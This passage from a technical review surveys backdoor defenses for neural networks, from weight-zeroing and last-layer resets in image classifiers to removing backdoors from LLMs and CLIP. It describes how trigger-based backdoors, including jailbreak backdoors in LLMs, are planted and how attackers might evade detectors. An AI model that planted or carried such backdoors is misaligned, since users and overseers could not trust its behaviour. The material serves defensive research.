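Less clean data mostly lowers accuracy. The average ASR stays between 2% and 3% whether the defender has 5,000 images or 250, while clean accuracy falls from 92.18% to 86.42%. More clean data doesn't hurt TSBD as it does RNP, probably because TSBD finishes with ordinary training, which benefits from extra examples.

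Like RNP, the method is less reliable when the attacker poisons little of the data. It worked at poisoning rates of 10% and 5% but less well at 1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weaker backdoor affects the weight changes less, making its neurons harder to identify. The defender also can't tell from the method when this has happened, since it is always possible to rank the neurons and zero the top 15%.

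### What zeroing costs

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of zeroing weights in the neurons with the highest NWC. For each, they zeroed weights in more neurons until the ASR first fell to 0.05% or lower, then measured clean accuracy. The averages below cover BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA.

| What is set to zero | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Every weight in the selected neurons | 74.2 |
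| The 70% of weights that changed most in each neuron | 71.6 |
| The 70% that changed most across all selected neurons | 82.3 |

TSBD chooses which weights to zero across all the selected neurons together, which preserves about eight points more accuracy than removing those neurons outright. Zeroing 70% of the weights in each neuron separately is worse than either. Lin and colleagues suspect that it leaves too much of the strongest backdoor neurons in place, so weights in more neurons have to be zeroed before the ASR reaches zero.

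Even the best version of zeroing lowers accuracy by about ten points, which would be too much if the defense had no second stage. The loss is far larger in a model that has no backdoor. In the rerun described in *TARE*, with the original schedule and the default settings, zeroing alone left the backdoored WaNet models at 78.0% accuracy and their never-poisoned counterparts at 45.7%. This may be because many of the weights that change most in a backdoored model matter little for clean images, while nearly all of those in a clean model matter.

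The number of neurons to cut is another setting a defender has to choose without seeing the ASR. According to *TARE*, the published code runs eleven values, from 1% to 90%, and doesn't select one. Lin and colleagues found performance stable over a wide range and credit the fine-tuning step with repairing the damage. The rerun partly supports this finding. With the corrected schedule, the backdoored models' final accuracy loss was 0.88 points when the code selected 30% of the neurons, 2.92 points at 50% and 27.33 points at 90%.

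### The attack success rate returns during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning restores most of the lost accuracy but also brings back some of the ASR. Lin and colleagues compared three versions of the defense on four attacks. The first four rows give the ASR and the last row gives average clean accuracy, all in percent.

| | Zeroing only | Zeroing, then ordinary fine-tuning | Zeroing, then penalized fine-tuning |
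|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, SSBA | 0.00 | 7.60 | 1.66 |
| ASR, Blended | 0.00 | 6.39 | 2.61 |
| ASR, LF | 0.00 | 5.57 | 2.64 |
| ASR, BadNets | 0.00 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| Average clean accuracy | 82.3 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

Zeroing accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. Fine-tuning without it left an ASR of 74.79% on SSBA, compared with 7.60% when zeroing came first. The penalty then removes most of what remains, with little or no loss of accuracy.

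The first column may not show the models that the other two columns started from. Its figures match the comparison of zeroing methods, where Lin and colleagues included more neurons until the ASR was almost zero. The last column matches results with the default setting of 15%. If the default leaves a higher ASR before fine-tuning, part of the apparent return is backdoor behavior that was never removed.

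Some ASR is also normal in models without a backdoor. In *TARE*, the never-poisoned CIFAR-10 twins that qualified as controls gave the target label to between 0.6% and 4.5% of triggered images. For the Blended trigger, models that had never been exposed to it did so 2–3% of the time. All four results with the penalty are within the general range, and the 2.61% for Blended is also within the range for that trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves ASR above the general range on Blended, LF and SSBA. However, controls had to score below 5% to qualify, which partly determines the top of the general range.

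An ASR of exactly zero is therefore stranger than one of 2%. The zeroed models get between 17% and 19% of clean images wrong, and some of those mistakes should land in the target class by chance. Perhaps zeroing stops the model from predicting that class at all. That would lower accuracy by about nine points on CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the test images, and the models lost about ten. Part of the ASR's return would then come from the model relearning the target class. The paper doesn't report accuracy by class, which would settle the question. Relearning the class can't explain the whole return, though, since ordinary and penalized fine-tuning reach about the same accuracy with very different ASRs on SSBA.

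After these allowances, a few percentage points remain on three attacks. Fine-tuning uses only clean images, so it can't teach the model the trigger from scratch. Something related to the trigger must have survived the zeroing, either in the selected neurons, which keep 30% of their weights, or in the 85% of neurons that the defender never touched. So an ASR near zero after zeroing is poor evidence that the backdoor was completely removed.

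The backdoor may have returned because the zeroed weights, which are free to change during fine-tuning, regained some of their former role. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have strengthened other connections that respond to the trigger, without involving the zeroed weights. A defender could test which explanation is right by holding the zeroed weights at zero while fine-tuning the rest. Lin and colleagues do something similar in a variant of fine-pruning that uses NWC to choose which neurons to prune and keeps them out of later training. The variant left a lower ASR than ordinary fine-pruning on most attacks, but it prunes whole neurons, so it can't serve as a control for TSBD.

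The step size affects the return more than the penalty does. Lin and colleagues varied the step size while keeping the penalty on. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover all eight attacks.

| Step size | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR, Blended | ASR, LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.43 | 6.69 | 0.57 | 3.50 |
| 0.01 (default) | 91.70 | 2.18 | 2.61 | 2.64 |
| 0.001 | 92.50 | 7.12 | 15.19 | 11.98 |
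| 0.0001 | 91.83 | 15.37 | 29.33 | 37.03 |

Removing the penalty raises the ASR for Blended from 2.61% to 6.39%, while cutting the step size to 0.0001 raises it to 29.33%. Small steps probably keep the weights close to their values after zeroing, so the model can recover its accuracy by relying on what remains of the original network, including the parts that respond to the trigger. Larger steps overwrite more of the original network. However, the ASRs for WaNet and Input-aware were lowest at the smallest step size.

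Lin and colleagues also found that varying $\alpha$ and $r$ made little difference, but they tested this only on BadNets, where ordinary fine-tuning already reduces the ASR to 1.69%. The test therefore gives little evidence about attacks on which the penalty matters. The step size is more worrying, because a defender can tune it only by clean accuracy. Tuning this way would favor 0.001 over the default, raising accuracy by 0.8 points but more than tripling the average ASR.

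## Unlearn and Relearn: resetting part of the last layer

Min, Pham and Sun presented Unlearn and Relearn (ULRL) in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. Like the two pruning methods, ULRL uses clean unlearning to identify suspicious neurons, but it looks only in the network's last layer. The defender gives the suspicious neurons new random weights, then retrains the network with a penalty that pushes those weights away from their old values.

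### In the last layer, a neuron is a class

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, which is 512 numbers long in PreAct-ResNet18. The last layer has one neuron for each class. Neuron $k$ uses its own weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ to compute a score,

$$z_k = w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k,$$

and the model predicts the class with the highest score. On CIFAR-10, then, ULRL chooses among ten neurons, and flagging one of them comes close to naming a target label.

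The update rule suggests why the target's neuron should stand out. One step of gradient ascent on an image with true class $y$ changes the weights of neuron $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k=\eta\,\big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\,\phi(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and the indicator is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the damaged model drifts toward the target label, as Li and colleagues reported. The target's neuron then moves in response to images from all nine other classes, while each of the other neurons moves mainly in response to images of its own class. But any class that the model drifts toward will stand out in this way, whether or not it has anything to do with a backdoor.

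### One Blended model from start to finish

Min and colleagues illustrate the method on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor, whose target is class 0 (airplane):

1. The defender runs gradient ascent on the clean images until accuracy falls to about 20%.
2. For each of the ten neurons, the defender measures how far the weights moved, much as in Neuron Weight Change (NWC). An outlier test then compares each neuron's change with the median change, in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). Neurons 0 and 6 score 23.20 and 12.43, far above the threshold of 3.5.
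3. The defender restores the original weights of the whole network.
4. The flagged neurons get random weights between about −0.06 and 0.06, and their constants go to zero. This resets $2\times(512+1)=1{,}026$ parameters in a network of more than 11 million.
5. The defender fine-tunes the whole network for 20 epochs with the penalty on the flagged neurons.

The ASR is 28.09% after three epochs of relearning and 0.49% by the eighth, and clean accuracy settles at 90.43%.

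By default, the defender resets at most two neurons, even if more exceed the threshold. The outlier test uses the median because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation, which can hide the neuron the defender is looking for.

Neuron 6 stands for frogs, which have no part in this attack, so the test gives a shortlist of possible target labels rather than a single one. Min and colleagues report that it usually picked the right neuron, except on the Blind attack. However, all but one of their attacks target class 0. The other, a "semantic" backdoor that makes the model classify green cars as frogs, targets class 6, and the test did flag neuron 6. But it also flagged neuron 6 in the Blended model, which makes this weaker evidence. As with exposed models, the results tables list only backdoored models, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

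### Pushing the new weights away from the old

Relearning minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta,w),y\big)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{ori}}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_i^{ori}\|},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the earlier layers, $w$ for those of the last layer and $S$ for the set of flagged neurons. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is the cosine similarity between each flagged neuron's current weights and its original ones, $w_i^{ori}$. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

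Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the reset alone brings the similarity near zero. The penalty mainly keeps training from raising it again. In the backdoored model, the features of both airplanes and triggered images score highly against the airplane neuron's old weights. If the new weights have to point in a different direction, the earlier layers must give airplanes different features for the neuron to recognize them. Training uses no triggered images, so their features don't have to change in the same way.

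The idea comes from Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which a different group, Min, Qin and colleagues, introduced in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). They developed it after finding that ordinary fine-tuning fails when the attacker poisons 5% of the data or less. At 1%, they found, the features of triggered images are tangled up with those of the target class. In tests at 1% and 0.5%, resetting the whole last layer and then fine-tuning the network lowered the average ASR only from 89.94% to 52.60%. Freezing the randomly reset layer and training only the layers before it lowered the average to 15.11%, but clean accuracy dropped by nearly three points. FST resets the whole last layer and trains the whole network, with a penalty on the inner product of the layer's current and original weights, $\langle w,w^{ori}\rangle$, and has no unlearning step.

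Min and colleagues tried the inner product in their own method, ULRL. On the Blended model, it left an ASR of 14.51% and a clean accuracy of 84.23%, compared with 0.54% and 91.83% for cosine similarity. This doesn't quite test FST, because FST holds the length of the weights fixed and the ULRL variant seems not to have done so. Without that limit, training can make the inner product ever more negative just by lengthening the weights.

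The cosine penalty can fall without any change in the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to the weights of all ten neurons shifts every class score by the same amount, which leaves predictions unchanged but can turn the flagged weights away from their old direction. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that the model's response to the trigger has changed.

### Results with 1% clean data

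The main test covers twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 500 clean images. BPP's trigger subtly reduces the number of colors in an image, and Blind plants its backdoor by tampering with the loss computation during training. Each table cell lists clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | FST | ULRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 89.21 / 0.16 | 88.96 / 2.70 |
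| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 91.75 / 11.50 | 91.83 / 0.54 |
| Blind | 83.32 / 99.94 | 91.97 / 0.00 | 92.25 / 0.00 |
| BPP | 91.00 / 100.00 | 92.04 / 0.72 | 91.86 / 0.09 |
| Label-consistent | 84.59 / 99.92 | 88.56 / 15.07 | 88.82 / 11.56 |
| SIG | 84.48 / 98.27 | 87.42 / 0.00 | 88.08 / 0.00 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 91.46 / 32.49 | 91.55 / 0.24 |
| SSBA | 92.88 / 97.86 | 90.79 / 4.66 | 90.69 / 0.66 |
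| Semantic | 91.06 / 100.00 | 91.06 / 20.00 | 90.83 / 0.00 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 92.07 / 0.08 | 91.46 / 0.00 |
| Trojan | 93.42 / 100.00 | 91.67 / 51.70 | 90.70 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 91.77 / 0.86 | 91.54 / 0.06 |

Min and colleagues give ULRL's average ASR as 1.23%, although the twelve individual figures average 1.32%. FST averaged 11.44%, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning averaged 6.60% but lost 9.61 points of accuracy. ULRL raised average accuracy by 0.66 points. That gain comes from the Blind, label-consistent and SIG models, which started below 85% accuracy. The other nine models lost about a point on average.

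The starting figures for eight of these attacks match those in the Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD) tests to two decimal places, so both teams probably used the same models. On those eight attacks, ULRL averaged 90.60% accuracy and 0.53% ASR with 500 clean images. TSBD averaged 91.70% accuracy and 2.18% ASR with 2,500 images, and 86.42% and 2.93% with 250. ULRL looks like the better choice for a defender with little data, at least on this network.

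The label-consistent attack had the highest remaining ASR, at 11.56%, and Min and colleagues found that doubling the clean data removed the rest of the backdoor. On traffic signs, the Blind backdoor still worked 22.83% of the time, and a larger step size removed it. However, a real defender wouldn't know that either model needed more work.

Results on VGG19 were weaker. The average ASR over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 was 9.96%, with 25.72% for WaNet and more than 10% for three others. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR on the same WaNet model to 1.17%. On traffic signs, a Blended backdoor in a VGG19 model still succeeded 34.21% of the time. The results may be weaker because VGG19 ends in several fully connected layers and ULRL resets neurons only in the last one. Min and colleagues again report that larger steps removed several of the surviving backdoors, but they had already set the step size and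 $\alpha$ separately for different networks and datasets.

On a vision transformer, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 94.06% to 0.55%, and accuracy fell by 2.14 points. Accuracy fell most for BadNets, by 5.37 points.

### Does the model still recognize the target class?

ULRL reduced the ASR of PreAct-ResNet18 to exactly 0.00% for all sixteen combinations of attack and dataset on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). As with TSBD's zeroed models, one explanation is that the repaired model no longer predicts the target class at all. With 1% of either training set, a reset neuron has only about five images from which to relearn its class.

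Another of the team's tests fits this explanation closely. They varied the maximum number of neurons to reset in a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor and 67.23% accuracy. If the model could no longer recognize any images from a class of average difficulty, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.67 percentage points. The last column gives the drop in accuracy predicted on this basis.

| Neurons reset | ASR (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Loss if those classes disappeared |
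|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 4.02 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 7.21 | 6.72 |

The match could be a coincidence, since fine-tuning on 500 images may also lower accuracy in the other classes. Until someone measures accuracy by class, an ASR of zero on these datasets is weak evidence that ULRL has separated the trigger from the class. The problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where losing one of ten classes would lower accuracy by about nine points and no model in the main test lost more than three.

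### Which step does the work?

Two ablations on CIFAR-10 help separate unlearning from relearning. In one, Min and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the rest of the method. In the other, they reset randomly chosen neurons, which makes the unlearning step unnecessary. Each cell gives the change in clean accuracy in points, then the ASR in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
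| Full ULRL | −2.36 / 2.70 | −1.64 / 0.54 | +0.29 / 0.06 |
| No penalty | −3.22 / 22.26 | −3.15 / 96.54 | +0.70 / 86.09 |
| 1 random neuron | −3.40 / 14.28 | −1.94 / 66.26 | +0.18 / 62.91 |
| 2 random neurons | −4.72 / 2.67 | −1.93 / 57.78 | −7.92 / 45.57 |
| 5 random neurons | −12.20 / 2.10 | −3.43 / 2.77 | −19.35 / 28.24 |
| All 10 neurons | −12.20 / 0.53 | −3.46 / 0.04 | −32.36 / 0.05 |

Without the penalty, the Blended and WaNet backdoors come back almost completely even though the defender has reset the neurons that unlearning flagged, so finding the right class is evidently not enough. Resetting all ten neurons removes all three backdoors without unlearning, but it reduces accuracy, and the loss is enormous for WaNet. So relearning removes the backdoor, and unlearning limits how much of the last layer the defender has to reset.

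Even that role is less clear on CIFAR-10 than the last row suggests. FST also resets all ten neurons, yet it lost only 2.11 points on BadNets and gained 0.52 on WaNet. The large losses in that row probably come from resetting all ten neurons with settings suited to one or two, which adds up ten penalties instead of one or two. Choosing which neurons to reset makes a much bigger difference with more classes. FST lost an average of 18.70 points on CIFAR-100 and 32.67 on Tiny ImageNet, while ULRL gained 2.26 and lost 1.68.

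The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$. On BadNets, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the ASR from 13.40% to 2.70% without reducing accuracy. Raising it to 1 lowered the ASR to 0.80% but reduced accuracy by three points.

### How much clean data, and how much poison

ULRL works best with 1% to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 to 1,000 images. With 50 or 100 images, several backdoors remain, including Blended, LF and SSBA. Min and colleagues suspect that so few images make it hard to identify the right neurons. Results improve greatly at 250 images but become less consistent at 2,500 and above. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also doesn't always improve with more data.

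Later work suggests that the diagnostic step can work with less clean data. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) applies repeated gradient ascent to ten clean images. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and a server combines their updates. The method, SURA, identified 95.2% of the malicious participants in tests on CIFAR-100 and wrongly flagged 1.65% of the honest ones. This task is easier than a ULRL user's, though, because the server can leave out a suspicious update instead of repairing a finished model.

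ULRL also works fairly well when the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. Against Blended, it left an ASR of 2.10% at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the two pruning methods become less reliable. At a rate of 0.1%, it lowered the ASR from 56.11% to 14.50%. Min and colleagues ran this test on only one attack.

### An attacker who knows where the defender will look

An outlier test works only if most of the neurons behave normally. If an attacker gives many classes their own triggers, or uses an all-to-all attack, there may be no outlier to find. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report no experiment on it. They suggest resetting the whole last layer, which they expect to slow training. Their ablation suggests this would also reduce accuracy, which fell by 12 points on BadNets and 32 on WaNet when they reset all ten neurons.

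An attacker could also try to keep the backdoor out of the last layer. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tests this strategy against HTell, a detector that examines only the end of the network. The attackers either froze the last layer's weights while planting the backdoor or constrained them during training. Both methods hurt detection, but moving the probe back to the last block of feature layers recovered much of the lost performance. ULRL may be harder to fool this way because it measures how the last layer's weights change during unlearning rather than their values beforehand. But its repair depends on changing how the earlier layers represent the target class, and an attacker who works mainly in those layers might make that change harder to achieve with 500 images.

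## Language and vision-language models with unknown triggers

In an image classifier, clean unlearning destroys one narrow skill, and the defender has examples of everything the model is supposed to do. This isn't true of a language model, or of a model like CLIP, which matches images with captions. Their developers trained them on far more data than any defender has. Gradient ascent on a few hundred clean examples could damage abilities that those examples don't cover.

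A brief search found no direct test of clean gradient ascent on a generative language model, though one may exist. The nearest results are the BERT experiments in *Expose Before You Defend*, which cover only text classification. For larger models, researchers have mostly tried to do poison unlearning without knowing the attacker's trigger. They either use a trigger of their own or estimate the real one from poisoned data or from the model.

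### Why clean unlearning may not carry over

Damage to general ability matters less if the defender discards the unlearned copy, as in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. But the defender still has to learn something about the backdoor from that copy. With a ten-class classifier, the obvious point to stop unlearning is 10% accuracy, which is chance level, and the model's most common prediction may then be the target label. A model that writes free text has no such stopping point and no short list of classes to check.

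The backdoor may also depend on abilities that unlearning destroys. A trigger that makes a model continue in French works only if the model can still write French. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the attention heads responding to such a trigger, which are components that carry information between words, largely overlap with those that normally set the output language. If ascent on clean text ruined those heads, the ASR would fall along with the model's general performance, and the defender would learn little about the backdoor.

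Even ordinary training on clean data can make a large model worse at other tasks. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) applied the defense CleanCLIP to a CLIP model with a BadNets backdoor, using 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was not part of this training, fell from 63.84% to 48.38%. They didn't try gradient ascent on clean data, but it would probably do more harm.

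Other recent defenses for language models also avoid ascent on clean text. In *Lethe* (2025), the defender trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the backdoored one. *Plato's Form* (2026) requires a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, which the defender compares to learn what backdoors typically change. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), the defender trains a language model to generate likely triggers, then fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered text with correct labels. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) still assumes the defender knows the trigger.

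### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

Bouger and colleagues studied models with several backdoors, removing one at a time to see what happened to the rest. They used six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger they planted was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight backdoors came in pairs, making the model:

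- continue in French or German;
- describe something positive or negative;
- write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- continue in all capitals or all lowercase.

To remove a backdoor, they continued training the model on ordinary web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, leaving the text that followed unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. It took 20 training steps on about 84 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoors still worked after a control run without triggers, so training on more clean text doesn't explain the results.

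On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. Removing other kinds of backdoor had the least effect on the two fixed-phrase backdoors, whose average ASR stayed near 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style.

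Removing a backdoor did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the backdoored Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6%, and the versions with one backdoor removed scored between 62.1% and 62.7%. Some models lost more when the backdoors were planted. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, fell from 60.3% to 54.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the continued training on web text, not to the backdoors, but a defender who planted a backdoor this way would have to accept it too.

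### Measuring whether two removals change the same parts

To explain why some removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changes each part of the model. For a component $\ell$, which is either an attention head or one of the blocks between attention layers, let $h_0^{(\ell)}(x)$ be its activation before a removal and $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ its activation after removal $i$. The average shift over a set of triggered texts $D$ is

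$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is usually the cosine distance. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals $i$ and $j$ adds up the differences:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

If one removal shifts three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and another shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

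To predict whether removing the German backdoor will suppress the French one, they compare the shifts this removal causes on French-triggered text with those caused by removing the French backdoor directly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor were those that ended with a CASD below 300. The ASR tended to stay high until the CASD fell to a critical value, then drop sharply.

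Across the six models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was roughly 0.7 to 0.95 when all the backdoors were pooled, but it was often lower for individual backdoors. On Llama 3.2 1B, the pooled correlation was 0.875, but the eight individual correlations averaged only 0.66, partly because the model had learned two of the backdoors weakly. Many of the data points also come from successive steps of the same training run, so they aren't independent.

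CASD measures how far each component moves but ignores the direction. Two removals could therefore have a distance of zero and still change the activations in different directions. A defender also can't calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because it requires the real trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed.

A simpler explanation for some of the transfer is that the model learns to ignore any run of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues tested this on one pair of backdoors by changing the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that other pairs had shown stronger transfer in the main experiment, so this test does not settle the question.

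Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant controlled backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also suppressing any that an attacker has planted. They didn't test this as a defense. Their closest experiment used the Gaperon models, which had acquired French and German backdoors during pretraining. They later planted a lowercase backdoor in the 8B model, and removing it also lowered the attack success rate of the French and German backdoors.

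### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this defense in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. In their main experiments, the unknown backdoor is a jailbreak, meaning that the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender uses 200 examples to plant a second jailbreak backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then another 200 to train the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger.

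These are the ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percent. Here, ASR is the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

| Attacker's trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

The dummy method also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but judging by the comparison with fine-tuning, refusal training alone doesn't account for the low ASRs. The model's helpfulness score on general questions rose slightly in all three cases. Mistral 7B's score, however, fell from about 4.6 to 4.0 or 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

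Some of the transfer may again come from similar-looking triggers. Before the defender planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33.33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5.05% of those with no trigger. But the models with style and sentence-structure backdoors barely responded to "BadMagic" at first, and the defense worked on them too. Iwahana and colleagues think that jailbreak backdoors share an internal mechanism that switches the model from refusal to compliance.

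When the dummy backdoor instead made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", removing it barely reduced the ASR of the jailbreak backdoor. The defender therefore needs to know what kind of behavior the attacker planted. This result is less hopeful than that of Bouger and colleagues, who found transfer between language and letter case. The two studies used very different amounts of training, so it isn't clear how far transfer between different behaviors can go.

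Both procedures use ordinary gradient descent to train the model to respond normally to triggered text. This is poison unlearning with a trigger that the defender controls, rather than clean unlearning.

### Training a model to ignore estimated triggers

Chapagain and colleagues take a different approach in Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), which they designed for text classifiers. They want to avoid the trigger shifting that gradient ascent can cause. For each clean text $x$, the defender makes a triggered copy $x^t$ and trains the model to treat the two alike. The loss is

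$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

with these four terms:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on clean text.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the clean text ($p$) and its triggered copy ($q$).
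- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=1-\cos\big(h(x),h(x^t)\big)$ measures how much their internal representations differ.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2$ keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model, $\theta_t$.

The triggers come from a distribution that the defender estimates from the poisoned training data. An existing detector, CUBE, groups the training texts by their internal representations and flags small, tight clusters. The defender then looks for words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in the flagged texts. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't do this because they don't have the poisoned data, which clean unlearning doesn't need.

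Chapagain and colleagues don't test triggers outside the estimated distribution, but the loss gives a good idea of what would happen. If $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$ for a pair of texts, a standard inequality limits the change in any class's probability to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, for example, adding the trigger can't change any probability by more than 0.1. This limit applies only to pairs where training has made the divergence that small.

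Suppose the defender finds the trigger "cf", but a second backdoor responds to "tq". If "tq" never appears in the triggered copies, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ do not directly train the model to change its response to it, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the weights near values where the second backdoor works. Removing the "cf" backdoor might still weaken the "tq" one, as some removals did in experiments by Bouger and colleagues, but a defender would have no reason to rely on this.

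For triggers that the pipeline finds, Chapagain and colleagues tested 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three attacks. The models included Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about 7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU had the smallest gap in 30 of the 45 combinations.

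On film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, for example, TICU left Llama 2 with a gap of 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the best competing method. But the competing method changed fewer negative reviews to the target label (5.96% versus 19.96%). The worst result was for Mistral on news topics with the same kind of trigger, where the repaired model still gave the target label to 69.07% of triggered texts from other classes.

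In these tests, a high ASR doesn't always mean that a backdoor has survived. Rewriting a text into an unusual structure makes it harder to classify, and a BERT model retrained on clean hate-speech data classified only 74.77% of such texts correctly. TICU's repaired BERT had almost the same accuracy, 74.65%, even though it gave the target label to 47.55% of the triggered texts from the other class.

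*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the poisoned training data. The method trains only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, and flags the tokens whose embeddings change most. It replaces the most-changed numbers with those of a meaningless padding token, then fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. On film reviews, this lowered BERT's ASR from 100% to 5.97% for a rare-word trigger and from 90.46% to 24.36% for a sentence-structure trigger. Like Neuron Weight Change, the method looks for the parameters that change most, but it measures changes from learning the poisoned data instead of from unlearning clean data.

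### Subtracting the trigger from CLIP

The method of Abdelraheem and colleagues, Trigger Removal by Backdoor Arithmetic (TBAR), begins by making the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model, with weights $\theta_b$, on triggered images that carry the target label. If the result is $\theta_{b+t}$, the change in the weights is an estimate of the direction that serves the trigger:

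$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b$$

The defender then moves the original model the opposite way:

$$\hat\theta_c=\theta_b-\alpha\,\hat\tau_t$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how far the weights move. The method is an example of task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract weight changes to give a model a skill or remove one. It relies on the clean and backdoor tasks occupying separate directions in weight space. This is a weaker requirement than using separate neurons, since two directions can involve the same weights.

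TBAR is closely related to gradient ascent on triggered images. After one plain descent step of size $\eta$, the weight change is $-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, so subtracting $\alpha$ times that change gives $\theta_b+\alpha\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, which is exactly one step of gradient ascent. With more steps the two methods differ, because gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit, while TBAR finds its direction by lowering a loss and then moves the weights in a straight line.

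When the defender doesn't know the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstruct one with DECREE, an existing method. It uses clean images to search for a small pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. They infer the target label from the model's predictions on images with that pattern. As $\alpha$ increased, the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working, so they keep raising $\alpha$ for about ten more increments, or until clean accuracy reaches a set limit.

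The main comparison uses CLIP models backdoored with 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. These results are for the larger of two models. The BadCLIP attack uses a patch optimized for CLIP. Contrastive fine-tuning, RoCLIP and CleanCLIP each use 100,000 clean pairs, while the methods with real triggers use 1,500 triggered pairs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

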